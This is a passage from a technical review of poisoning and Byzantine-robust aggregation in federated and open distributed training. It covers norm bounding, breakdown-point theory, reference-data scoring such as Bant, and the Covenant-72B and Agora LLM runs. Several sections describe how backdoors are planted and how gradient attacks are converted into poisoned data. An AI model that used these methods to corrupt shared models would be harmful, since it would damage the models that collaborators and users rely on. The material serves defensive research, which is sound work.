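The main advantage of norm bounding is that it needs little computation, about as much as plain averaging and far less than Krum in a large round. It also loses little accuracy when no client is malicious. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 honest clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that norm bounding and the trimmed mean both matched the 86.6% accuracy of plain averaging. The coordinate-wise median reached 84.2%, and Krum only 46.9%.

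### A limit on the size of each dataset

A client that trains on more data takes more steps and usually sends a longer update. In the FEMNIST tests of Shejwalkar and colleagues, an average client had about 20 examples and took 10 steps, going through the examples five times in batches of ten. A client with 20,000 mislabelled examples would take 10,000 steps. The original federated averaging algorithm would also give that client a thousand times the weight of an average one.

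The training program can prevent this by capping the number of examples it uses from each client. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a phone could process at most 100 times the average amount of data in a round. They report that data poisoning within this limit had a negligible effect even under plain averaging with 10% of clients compromised, although they say elsewhere that the effect under plain averaging depends on the dataset. A cap does nothing against a model poisoner, who need not train on any data, so a server would normally combine the cap with norm bounding.

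### What the tests found

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated systems with 34,000 clients for FEMNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. The server drew 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the other two. The researchers also designed stronger attacks than those in earlier studies. Their model poisoning attack trains the model to increase its loss, then adjusts the length of the resulting update to suit the server's aggregation rule.

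The table shows the accuracy they reported in 2021 for plain averaging, in per cent.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust at realistic levels of attack. Their results for data poisoning support this, but those for model poisoning do not. On FEMNIST, about three compromised clients out of 34,000 lowered the model's accuracy by ten percentage points. In the same paper, they call a smaller drop in accuracy, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a production system, because a competitor could benefit and the provider might never notice.

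Their accuracy measure also makes plain averaging look better than it is. They report the highest accuracy reached in any round, which may predate the attack. Yet a model poisoner can multiply its update by an enormous number, and they note that a single such update stops the model from learning any further. With three compromised clients and 50 clients drawn in each of 500 rounds, the server has about an 89% chance of selecting at least one of the three during training, and is more likely than not to do so by round 160. The server could go back to an earlier version of the model, but the attacker would still have stopped the training.

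The exact figures are uncertain too. The paper's introduction gives the FEMNIST losses shown in the table (2 points for data poisoning and 10 for model poisoning), but a later section gives about 5 and 2. The CIFAR-10 figure for model poisoning is hard to interpret because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

The case for simple limits is stronger than that for plain averaging. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum (which averages several updates chosen by Krum) or the trimmed mean, most attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point even when 1% of clients were compromised. With 10% compromised, norm bounding did better than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST. But in a long, steady attack, where 0.1% of clients poisoned the model over 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by up to 5 points with norm bounding and not at all with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean.

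### What federated learning platforms offer

Few platforms for building or simulating federated learning seem to include robust rules. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 14 platforms and found that all offer federated averaging and some form of privacy protection, but 11 list no protection against harmful updates. The other three, IBM's platform, Alibaba's FederatedScope and Flower, offer Krum. Chen and colleagues attribute the low adoption of robust rules to their complexity, heavy computation and need for extra infrastructure, so low adoption does not show that the rules are unnecessary.

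Norm bounding may be more common than the survey suggests. Twelve of the platforms offer differential privacy, which hides any one person's influence on a model by adding random noise. Systems that use it often limit the size of each client's update before adding the noise, which is norm bounding.

Secure aggregation, a different privacy technique that half of the platforms offer, makes norm bounding harder. Clients hide their individual updates so that the server learns only the total, which means it cannot measure the length of a single update. The server can instruct clients to shorten their own updates, but a model poisoner can ignore the instruction unless the system also requires a cryptographic proof that each update is within the limit.

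### How often an attacker takes part

Many studies of attacks have assumed that adversarial clients take part in every round. Chen and colleagues instead select clients at random and calculate how much this weakens an attacker, assuming that the server draws 10 of 100 clients in each round. They find that an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four in a round. They call an attack that lasts five rounds "almost impossible" and put its chance at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

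The second figure is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times in a row. An attacker with ten clients needs only one of them to be picked each time. The chance that all ten places go to the 90 honest clients is (90/100) · (89/99) · … · (81/91), or about 33%, so at least one adversarial client takes part in about 67% of rounds. The chance that adversarial clients take part in all of five given consecutive rounds is about 13%, and such a streak is almost certain to occur at some point in 500 rounds of training. The first calculation is correct, but an attacker does not need four clients in a round if the server uses a plain average.

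In a large system, the chance that a round includes at least one compromised client is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the compromised fraction and n is the number of clients in the round.

| Compromised fraction | Clients per round | Rounds with at least one compromised client |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
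| 0.1% | 5,000 | 99% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to random client selection, but they tested rounds of only 25 or 50 clients, no larger than the smallest typical rounds in deployed systems. They also found that model poisoning does more damage under plain averaging when the server selects more clients, so their results may not carry over to large rounds. Norm bounding does not have this problem because, although a larger round is more likely to include an attacker, each compromised client has a smaller share of the average.

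### Backdoors under more realistic conditions

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. They acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in a system with state-of-the-art defences. Chen and colleagues studied backdoors more closely, using a test system called TFLlib.

The experiments simulated 100 clients on six datasets, two each of images, text and tables. The server drew ten clients per round and combined their updates by plain averaging. Between 1% and 10% of all clients were adversarial, and these could not see honest clients' updates. In the realistic version, clients had different mixes of classes, slower devices trained for fewer passes over their data, and clients with poor connections sometimes failed to deliver an update. These differences can hinder attackers too, because an attack that needs extra computation may miss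 the server's deadline.

Chen and colleagues measured how often each backdoor worked over the last 10% of rounds, instead of only at the end. Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets when clients had identical devices, similar data and reliable connections. Under realistic conditions, success depended much more on the attack and the dataset.

| Data | Results under realistic conditions |
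|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, film reviews and news articles | Several attacks still had high success rates |
| Hospital records from Texas | An attack using rare inputs stayed effective; three others did much worse |
| Shopping records | An attack that splits its trigger among clients worked at one adversarial share but ruined ordinary accuracy; one that tries to replace the shared model mostly failed |

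A larger share of adversarial clients did not always make an attack more successful. The success of some attacks also varied widely from round to round, so measuring it only at the end could have greatly overstated or understated it. Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the risk, but that backdoors remain a real threat. They also implemented untargeted attacks such as ALIE and sign flipping, but left the results out of the March 2026 version because they were incomplete.

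The study by Chen and colleagues gives only limited support to the case for simple limits. Its adversarial shares of 1% to 10% are 10 to 1,000 times those that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, and would mean 10 million to 100 million phones in an app the size of Gboard. Chen and colleagues tested no defences, so their results do not show whether norm bounding would have stopped the successful backdoors. They argue that a realistic attacker would avoid enlarging its updates, because this visibly harms the model. Limiting the length of updates might therefore have little effect on such an attacker.

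### The separate argument for banks and hospitals

The argument that adversaries control only a tiny share of clients does not work for a group of five hospitals, where one member is a fifth of the group. For cross-silo systems, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely instead on the members' contracts and professionally maintained software. They argue that a model poisoner would have to break into a bank or hospital and stay there unnoticed throughout training, whereas intruders in an ordinary data breach steal information quickly and do not change the institution's systems. A member that attacked the others would be breaking its contract, and one that hacked another member would also risk prosecution. They conclude that model poisoning is not a practical threat in this setting, but they did not test this conclusion.

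They did test data poisoning, with 50 institutions that each held data from an equal number of people. They corrupted the data of a small percentage of these people, either spread evenly across the institutions or concentrated in a few. Neither version had a noticeable effect, even under plain averaging, because there was far more clean data than corrupted data.

The result is less reassuring for a small group of clients, or for errors that affect a whole institution. If one of five hospitals records a diagnosis under the wrong code, all its records of that diagnosis are wrong, and they may be a large part of the group's total. The hospital has broken no contract and may not know about the mistake. A contract can specify who pays for the damage but does not remove the error from the model. Norm bounding would help if a bug made the hospital's update far too large, but it may do little about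 wrong labels.

### Training runs that anyone may join

The small fractions for phones also depend on fake identities being hard to create. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a deployed system has adequate protection against fake clients. They argue that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before it uses federated learning. Fake accounts are common, and their paper cites a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion of them that year.

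Some systems deliberately let anyone join. The 2025 survey *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* lists fake identities among the most critical threats to these systems. It also notes that cryptographic checks alone have trouble detecting subtle malicious updates.

Several recent projects have trained large language models this way. Participants supply computing power instead of private data, so these projects are not federated learning in the usual sense, but they also have to combine work from strangers. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes a 1.2-billion-parameter model that anyone with an internet connection could help train without approval or identification. The coordinating system, Gauntlet, scores each contribution and pays participants for useful work.

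In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, but the system combined at most 20 updates in a round and 16.9 on average. Each participant whose update was included therefore supplied at least 5% of the round, the same share that 50 million phones would have among a billion. Participants were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, so joining was expensive, but an attacker would have needed only one such set to reach 5%.

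Norm bounding was only part of the protection. The system scaled updates relative to the median length in the round, so that no participant could dominate by sending a very long one. Unlike a fixed limit, the median adjusts as honest updates become shorter or longer during training. A validator also tested some updates by applying each one to the model and measuring whether the loss on a small batch of data fell. Each participant was assigned data to train on, and if an update improved the model more on other data, the participant received a negative score. This discourages copying, which the Mimic attack relies on.

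Lidin and colleagues report that the finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1% and Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. The run shows that strangers can train a large model together under these checks, but there may have been no determined attacker among them. An update that lowers the ordinary loss while planting a backdoor could still receive a good score.

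The operators of another open run relied more on controlling entry. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 machines contributed by participants. A central service checked each machine's software before letting it join. The operators split the model into seven stages, ran the first and last themselves, and gave each participant only one of the stages in between. Machines working on the same stage combined their parameters by a weighted average, which offers little protection if a participant gets past the software check and sends false values.

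The run is better evidence about unreliable clients. The training loss stayed close to that of a conventional run, although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. In separate tests on models with about a billion parameters, training got worse only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging, and it recovered fully once the system removed the failing machines.

A federated server could not copy Covenant's checks exactly, because it cannot see the data that a client trained on. It could test each update on a small dataset of its own, but this would take extra computation for every client in the round. A hospital with unusual patients might also get a low score if the server's dataset lacks the cases that its update helps with.

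## How large a share of adversarial clients can be tolerated when data differ

In a small group of hospitals or an open training run, adversarial clients may supply a large share of the updates. The share that training can tolerate depends on how much the honest clients' data differ, because an attacker can pass for an honest client with unusual data.

Suppose seven clients each report a number, up to two of them may be adversarial, and the server wants the average of the honest numbers. Five clients report 0 and two report 10. If the two 10s come from attackers, the honest average is 0. If the attackers are two of the clients that reported 0, the honest numbers are three 0s and two 10s, which average 4. The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which will be wrong by at least 2 in one of them.

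Neither a better aggregation rule nor more rounds of training can remove this error. If the two clients had reported 1,000 instead of 10, the honest average would be 0 or 400, and the error would be at least 200. The server therefore cannot guarantee any bound on the error unless there is a limit on how far honest clients differ.

The unavoidable error is smaller for a client that relies only partly on the group, because an honest client can trust its own number. At a collaboration level of λ = 0.5, the target for an honest client that reported 0 is either 0 or 2, so its unavoidable error is 1 instead of 2. At λ = 0 there is no such error.

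### A better measure of honest differences

Bounded gradient dissimilarity requires a limit G that holds for every model θ, and some tasks have no such limit. In the regression example from Allouah and colleagues in the first section, one client's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0, so the gap between them has no upper limit. Yet θ = 0 is optimal for both clients, because it minimizes the first client's loss, ½θ², and the second client's loss is constant.

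Allouah and colleagues therefore use a condition called (G, B)-dissimilarity, which researchers had already used for federated learning without adversaries. It requires that, for every θ,

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L̄(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L̄(θ)‖²,

where the sum runs over the honest clients. Honest gradients may now differ more when the average gradient is large, which usually means that the model is still far from the best one. In the example, the average gradient is θ/2 and its square is θ²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

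Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) explain in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that G reflects how far the clients' best models lie from the group's, while B reflects differences in the scale of their gradients. B can be 0 when clients estimate averages, because their losses all curve equally. In regression, B is positive when some clients have larger inputs than others, because larger inputs make the loss curve more steeply.

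Allouah and colleagues prove that if every client's loss is convex and smooth, B² never needs to exceed 2s/μ − 1, where s is the largest smoothness constant of any honest client and μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the average loss. This bound can be higher than necessary. In the example, s is 1 and μ is ½, so the formula gives B² = 3, although B² = 1 is enough.

### Why the limit can be far below one half

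Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error for a shared model unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The proof uses the same idea as the example with seven clients, but with losses that differ in steepness as well as in where they are lowest. In the smallest case there are three clients, one of which may be adversarial. Their losses are

- ½(θ − z)² for client 1,
- θ²/(2K) for client 2, where K is large, so that this loss is almost flat,
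- ½θ² for client 3.

An adversarial client can behave exactly as if it had the loss listed for it, so the server sees the same three losses whichever client is adversarial. If client 3 is adversarial, the average loss of clients 1 and 2 is lowest at zK/(K + 1), which is very close to z because client 2's loss changes little as the model changes. If client 1 is adversarial, the average loss of clients 2 and 3 is lowest at 0. Any model the server chooses is therefore wrong by at least about z/2 in one of the two cases.

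With B = 1, the honest clients satisfy the condition in both cases as long as z² is at most 4KG². For G = 1 and K = 100, z can be as large as 20, and the unavoidable error is then about 9.9. For K = 10,000, z can be as large as 200, and the error is about 100. With G and B fixed, the error grows without limit as client 2's loss gets flatter. One adversarial client in three is exactly the breakdown point for B = 1. A smaller B would limit K, because a steep loss and an almost flat one could not both belong to honest clients.

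The table shows the breakdown point for several values of B², and the largest number of adversarial clients below it.

| B² | Breakdown point | Largest f among 5 clients | Largest f among 20 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 33% | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 20% | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 10% | 0 | 1 |

With B² = 3, a group of five hospitals has no guarantee against even one adversarial member.

This is a worst-case result, meaning that every algorithm fails on some group of clients with the given G and B. A particular group with B² = 3 might still tolerate more than 20% adversarial clients if its honest clients differ from one another in a less harmful way than those in the proof.

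### How the error grows below the limit

Even below the breakdown point, the attackers cause some unavoidable error. For any algorithm that returns a model θ̂, Allouah and colleagues show that in the worst case

L̄(θ̂) − L* ≥ f · G²/(8μ · (n − (2 + B²)f)),

where L* is the lowest possible average loss over the honest clients. With 20 clients and B² = 1, the fraction f/(n − 3f) is 3/11 for three adversarial clients and 6/2 for six. Doubling the number of attackers therefore multiplies the bound by 11. If B were 0, it would multiply it by only 3.5.

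Similarly, the squared length of the average gradient is at least (G²/4) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) in the worst case. The example with seven clients meets this bound exactly. Three 0s and two 10s have an average squared distance of 24 from their mean, so G² is 24 and B is 0. The bound is then (24/4) · (2/3) = 4, the square of the unavoidable error of 2.

Robust gradient descent comes close to these limits. If the server's rule has robustness coefficient κ, the squared error of its result is at most κG² + κB²‖∇L̄(θ)‖². As long as κB² is below 1, this error is smaller than the gradient itself when the model is far from a good one, so training still makes progress. After enough steps, the average squared gradient is at most about

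κG²/(1 − κB²).

With the lowest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), the condition κB² < 1 would hold exactly when f/n < 1/(2 + B²), and the error would be four times the lower bound. In 2023, Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with that κ. Nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM) gives a κ of the same order but with a larger constant, so its error has the same order as the lower bound, but its guarantee holds only up to a smaller share of adversarial clients.

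*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* has since narrowed the gap with a rule related to centred clipping and to the Huber estimator, which behaves like a mean for nearby values and like a median for distant ones. The rule's κ is 2f/(n − 3f). With 5 adversarial clients out of 100, that is 0.12, compared with 0.35 for the trimmed mean and a lowest possible value of 0.06. The condition κB² < 1 allows adversarial shares below 1/(3 + 2B²), which is 20% for B² = 1 and 11% for B² = 3. With the trimmed mean's proven κ, the corresponding limits are only about 11% and 5%. For B² = 1, neither the impossibility result nor this rule's guarantee covers shares between 20% and 33%.

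A better proof cannot close this gap if κ is all that is known about the rule. Ruan and colleagues show that an error of order κG²/(1 − κB²) is then unavoidable for robust gradient descent.

Attackers can also slow training. In Allouah and colleagues' guarantee, the number of training steps is proportional to 1/(1 − κB²), so it is twice as large when κB² is 0.5 as when it is 0. They also saw slower training in their experiments, but left open whether any algorithm could avoid it.

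### Tests of the breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues first tested a regression task that theories with a fixed G do not cover. They gave each of seven honest clients a single, different data point from the public mg dataset and added three adversarial clients, making 30% of the clients adversarial. The server used NNM with the trimmed mean for 40,000 steps, and training still converged under the sign flipping, Fall of Empires, ALIE and Mimic attacks. The breakdown point allows a 30% share only if B² is below about 1.3, but the researchers do not report B for this task.

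To look for the breakdown point, they trained a logistic regression model on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit. They added between one and nine adversarial clients that used sign flipping. The server combined NNM with the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the clients were adversarial, well below the half that earlier theory allowed.

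This result agrees with a limit that falls as honest clients differ more, but it does not confirm the formula. A breakdown point of 25% would require B² to be 2, and nobody measured B² independently. The researchers estimated G and B from gradients at 101 points on a line between the best model and a very distant one. For each f, they chose the pair that minimized the error bound, considering only values of B² for which the adversarial share did not exceed the breakdown point, so these estimates cannot predict where training will fail. The four combinations might also have failed because of their own weaknesses, since all use NNM and none has the lowest possible κ.

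In a third test, Allouah and colleagues compared their upper bound with the measured loss. They returned to the mg dataset because they could calculate s and μ exactly for regression, this time using 20 honest clients and up to 19 adversarial ones. The bound predicted the loss well when few clients were adversarial. When more than a quarter were, it exceeded the loss of the untrained model and so was of no use, though the bound and the measured loss still had similarly shaped curves. The match is partly due to the researchers using the largest κ they observed during training, which may be far below the proven value.

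### Whether the differences fade during training

The breakdown point depends on B, which is normally assumed rather than calculated from the clients' data. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) calculate B for regression in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* and find that it can be made very small. In their set-up, each honest client has its own true model and draws a batch of τ new examples in every round.

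Suppose two honest clients have the same true slope θ*, and their inputs have an average square of 1. With the loss (θx − y)² and no noise, a client's gradient is 2(θ − θ*) times the average of x² in its batch. By chance, this average might be 0.9 for one client and 1.1 for the other. If θ is 10 above θ*, the gradients are 18 and 22, which average 20. Each gradient's squared distance from that average is 4, which is one hundredth of the average's square, 400, so B² is 0.01. When θ is only 1 above θ*, the gradients are 1.8 and 2.2, and the squared distance is 0.04, so the differences between clients shrink as the model improves. Larger batches also bring both averages of x² closer to 1, and B² falls in proportion to 1/τ.

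For linear regression, Toso and colleagues prove that with high probability the average squared gradient over T rounds is, up to constant factors, at most

E₀/T + (κ + ω²/(n − f)) · Γ + (κ + 1/(n − f)) · N/τ.

E₀ is the error of the starting model. ω² takes the place of B² and shrinks roughly as 1/τ. N depends on the noise in the labels and the number of parameters. Γ is the average squared distance between the true models of pairs of honest clients. The condition κB² < 1 is no longer needed, because a large enough batch can offset any fixed κ, so the guarantee covers any minority of adversarial clients.

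However, longer training and more data do not remove the term κΓ. With 9 adversarial clients out of 20, κ is at least 4.5, compared with at least 0.21 when there are three. The error is then still bounded, but the model may not be useful. In the example with seven clients, the server could not determine whether the honest average was 0 or 4, even though all the losses had the same curvature.

The result is consistent with the breakdown point because its assumptions exclude the groups of clients used in the impossibility proof. That proof needs some honest clients with steep losses and others with almost flat ones. Toso and colleagues assume that every honest client's inputs are uncorrelated and equally spread in all directions, which gives all clients the same curvature if they have enough data. A client could rescale its inputs to meet this assumption, but rescaling may make the clients'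 true slopes differ. Suppose two clients share a true slope of 2, but one has inputs of typical size 1 and the other has inputs of typical size 3. After each rescales its inputs to size 1, their slopes are 2 and 6, so Γ is no longer zero.

Toso and colleagues also assume that inputs are bounded and that large label errors are rare. They extend the result to nonlinear models if all honest clients' inputs have the same distribution, the model's outputs change only gradually with its parameters, and the average loss has a large gradient wherever it is well above its minimum. The required batch size then grows with the number of parameters. A network with 300,000 parameters and κ = 0.25 would need about 75,000 new examples per client per round, ignoring constants that depend on the problem. They leave the case of a fixed dataset to future work.

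Other researchers change what the clients train so that their gradients differ less, either by sharing only a representation or by changing the loss. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) reweights the classes so that clients with different mixes of labels all train towards the same mix. The differences between honest gradients then vanish as each client's dataset grows. Adversarial clients can still influence the shared mix, and they shift it most by putting all their weight on the class that honest clients weight least. This approach suits clinics that see the same diseases in different proportions, but it would not help if the same disease looked different at each clinic.

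*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) assumes less about the differences, requiring a limit on them only at the starting model, where some limit always exists. The guarantee depends on the size of that limit, so large differences can still do harm.

### Using trusted reference data

A server with some data of its own can test updates directly, without assuming that most clients are honest. *Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes a method with five steps per round.

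1. The server sends out the current model, and each client returns a gradient.
2. For each gradient, the server takes a trial step and measures how much the loss on its reference data falls.
3. It divides each fall by the total of all the falls to get the client's score. A client whose gradient raises the loss gets a score of zero.
4. It averages this score with the client's previous weight, so that one unlucky batch does not cost an honest client all its influence.
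5. It updates the model with the weighted sum of the gradients, but leaves out any that raised the loss in this round.

For example, if three gradients change the reference loss by −0.03, −0.01 and +0.05, the clients' scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Molodtsov and colleagues also propose two variants. AutoBant searches for the weights that minimize the reference loss. SimBant scores a client by how closely the predictions of its updated model match those of a model updated on the server's own data.

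The researchers claim that their approach needs only one reliably honest participant instead of a majority. This is true of their theorems, but they count the server as an honest participant because it holds the reference data. If the server were the only honest participant, nobody else's data would need to be useful, and the server could train alone.

The theorems also assume that honest clients are fairly similar. Each honest gradient's squared distance from the average gradient must be at most δ₁ plus δ₂ times the squared length of that average, with δ₂ no larger than 1/12. This implies that B² is at most 1/12, so the ordinary breakdown point is already at least 48%. The method's theoretical advantage is therefore that it can tolerate an adversarial majority, but the theorems don't cover clients with a large B.

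After long training with small steps, the guarantee bounds the average squared gradient by 3δ₁ plus an error that shrinks as the reference dataset grows. Unlike κG², the term 3δ₁ does not fall when there are fewer attackers. If B is 0 and δ₁ equals G², the Huber-type rule has the better guarantee whenever fewer than about 27% of clients are adversarial. In practice δ₁ is usually larger than G², because it must cover the most unusual honest client, not just the average one, so the Huber-type rule would keep its advantage up to a higher share.

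This remaining error reflects a weakness of reference data, which identify the correct answer only if they represent the honest clients as a group. In the example with seven clients, suppose the server's reference data average 0 and its current estimate is also 0. Any step towards 10 raises the reference loss, so the server ignores the two clients that reported 10. Its answer is exactly right if those clients are attackers, but if they are honest it is wrong by 4, twice the error of answering 2.

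### How well reference data work in tests

Molodtsov and colleagues tested their methods on heart recordings from five hospitals, each with between 10,000 and 20,000 records. The 100 reference recordings came from a separate public dataset, so no hospital had to hand over patient data. The table shows F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A model's F1 score combines the share of true cases it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The percentages show what share of the hospitals were adversarial.

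| Method | No attack | Wrong labels (60%) | Random gradients (60%) | Fall of Empires (80%) | ALIE (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Centred clipping with NNM | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| AutoBant | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| SimBant | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

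Bant and SimBant kept working when three or four of the five hospitals were adversarial, which no rule can guarantee without extra information. The ALIE column is the fairest comparison with ordinary robust aggregation because the attackers were a minority only there, and Bant was still clearly better than clipping with NNM. Trusted data alone are not enough, since FLTrust, an earlier method that also uses them, failed under three of the four attacks, and AutoBant did badly when hospitals had wrong labels.

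The comparison does not include a hospital training alone. With four adversarial hospitals, the only honest one left has at least 10,000 records. A model trained on those records alone might have matched the 0.68 to 0.78 that the new methods achieved, without any risk from the other hospitals.

The researchers also ran tests on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and 500 reference images. In most of these tests, every client had the same mix of classes, so the reference images represented all of them well. For clients with different mixes (a Dirichlet parameter of α = 0.5), the main paper shows results only for the three new methods, under the ALIE and random-gradient attacks. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether reference data help more than robust aggregation when honest clients' data differ, which is the hardest case for the server.

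Ruan and colleagues object that a server often has no clean dataset. Molodtsov and colleagues reply that it is practical to assume a small public or synthetic one, and the test with heart recordings supports their view for that task. Public data that resemble what people type on their phones would be harder to find. In a round with 5,000 phones and 500 reference examples, the trial steps would also require 2.5 million extra predictions.

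A hospital that wants a model for its own patients can use their records as reference data. Scoring other clients' updates on those records biases the model towards its own patients, which suits its purpose. A hospital with only 20 records has the most to gain from collaborating, but its scores would be very noisy.

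## Whether faulty clients and poisoned data do as much harm as arbitrary messages

Most of the guarantees described so far hold even if an adversarial client sends arbitrary messages. A hospital that records diagnoses under the wrong code can send a much narrower range of updates, because its program still computes a real gradient from its records. If such failures do less harm than arbitrary messages, a rule built for the worst case may discard useful updates for little benefit.

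The harm from faulty clients and poisoned data depends on how much they can change the updates. Wrong labels can change a gradient only by a limited amount, and plain averaging sometimes works better against them than robust aggregation rules do. But an attacker who can make up any data can do nearly as much damage as one who writes the updates directly.

### Invented data and invented updates

Poisoned data are enough to cause the unavoidable error in the previous section's seven-client example, because two attackers could report 10 by holding data that average 10.

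Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) turned this observation into a general result in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*. They assume that the gradient can be small only when the loss is close to its minimum, a weaker condition than strong convexity. If f clients hold entirely poisoned data, no algorithm can guarantee an excess loss below the order of (f/n) · G²/μ. The trimmed mean with momentum achieves the same order even when those f clients send arbitrary vectors. Preparing for arbitrary messages rather than only for poisoned data therefore weakens the server's guarantee by at most a constant factor.

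An earlier paper, *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022), makes a stronger connection by converting one attack into the other. It studies personalised training in which every client has its own model and a penalty ties that model to a shared one. In each round, a client sends the gradient of its penalty, which pulls the shared model towards its own. An attacker can use false data to get the same result as sending false gradients, in three steps.

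1. The attacker works out which constant gradient would hold the shared model at its target.
2. It finds a local model that would produce this gradient if the client followed the rules.
3. It uses that local model to label a large dataset, so that the ordinary training program learns the model from the data.

Suppose nine honest clients have each learned a slope of 1 and have enough data to keep it there. With a squared penalty, the shared slope is the average of the ten local slopes. An attacker who controls the tenth client and wants a shared slope of −5 needs a local slope of −59, and can get one by giving the client's program many points on the line y = −59x, while the program does every calculation correctly.

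For the conversion to work, a client with enough consistent data must be able to recover the model that generated them, whatever the other clients do. Linear and logistic regression provably meet this condition. The losses must also be convex, the step size constant, and the false gradients must converge. Neural networks generally fail the recovery condition because different parameters can produce the same predictions. The theory can still cover a final layer trained on fixed features, provided the attacker can create inputs with any features it needs.

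In a test on MNIST, ten honest clients held 6,000 images each, and an attacker tried to make the shared model label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attacker succeeded with 2,000 invented images. A cap on dataset size would not have stopped this attack, since each honest client held three times as many images. But some pixel values were outside the range of a real image, and a version with valid pixels needed many more images. The underlying gradient attack failed when the researchers replaced the squared penalty with one that limits each client's influence on the shared model.

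Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, extended the idea to neural networks by searching for data points whose gradients imitate harmful ones. In a worst-case scenario, poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced a network to random guessing. Non-convexity therefore does not protect a neural network, even though the equivalence proof requires convexity.

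### When the plain average does better

An attacker who can change only labels has less power. Suppose nine honest clients report six 0s and three 10s, which average 3.33. A tenth client is faulty but can report only values from 0 to 10. The plain mean of all ten can then be wrong by up to 0.67, the trimmed mean by up to 0.83, and the median by up to 3.33. If the faulty client could report anything, the plain mean could be wrong by any amount, while the trimmed mean would still be wrong by at most 0.83.

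Peng, Li and colleagues analysed this case in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) using two distances. The first, ξ, is the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average. The second, A, is the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and that same average. If f of the n clients have poisoned labels, they can move the plain mean by at most (f/n) · A. The table below shows the order of the resulting upper bound on the average squared gradient after long training. Its last column applies when A is about as large as ξ.

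| Rule | General bound | Bound when A is of the same order as ξ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (f/n)² · A² | (f/n)² · ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | ρ² · ξ² | (f/n)² · ξ²/(1 − 2f/n)² |
| Centred clipping | ρ² · ξ² | (f/n) · ξ² |
| Lowest possible for any rule | (f/n)² · min(A², ξ²) | (f/n)² · ξ² |

Here each robust rule has a factor ρ, which works like κ but multiplies the distance of the most unusual honest client instead of the average spread. No rule can have a ρ below the smaller of 1 and (f/n)/(1 − 2f/n). With one poisoned client in ten, that minimum is 0.125, so the plain mean has a better bound than any robust rule as long as A is below 1.25ξ. The trimmed mean's proven ρ is about 1.1, so the plain mean has a better bound than the trimmed mean until A exceeds about 11ξ.

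These comparisons are useful only if A is limited. Peng and colleagues prove that it is for softmax regression, a linear method for several classes. The gradient for one example is at most twice as long as the example's input vector, whatever its label. The result covers only poisoned labels, because an attacker who can change the inputs could raise this limit by multiplying the pixel values by 1,000. Peng and colleagues also show that ξ is about as large as A can be when every honest client holds a different class. If all honest clients have similar data, ξ is small and robust rules have the better guarantee.

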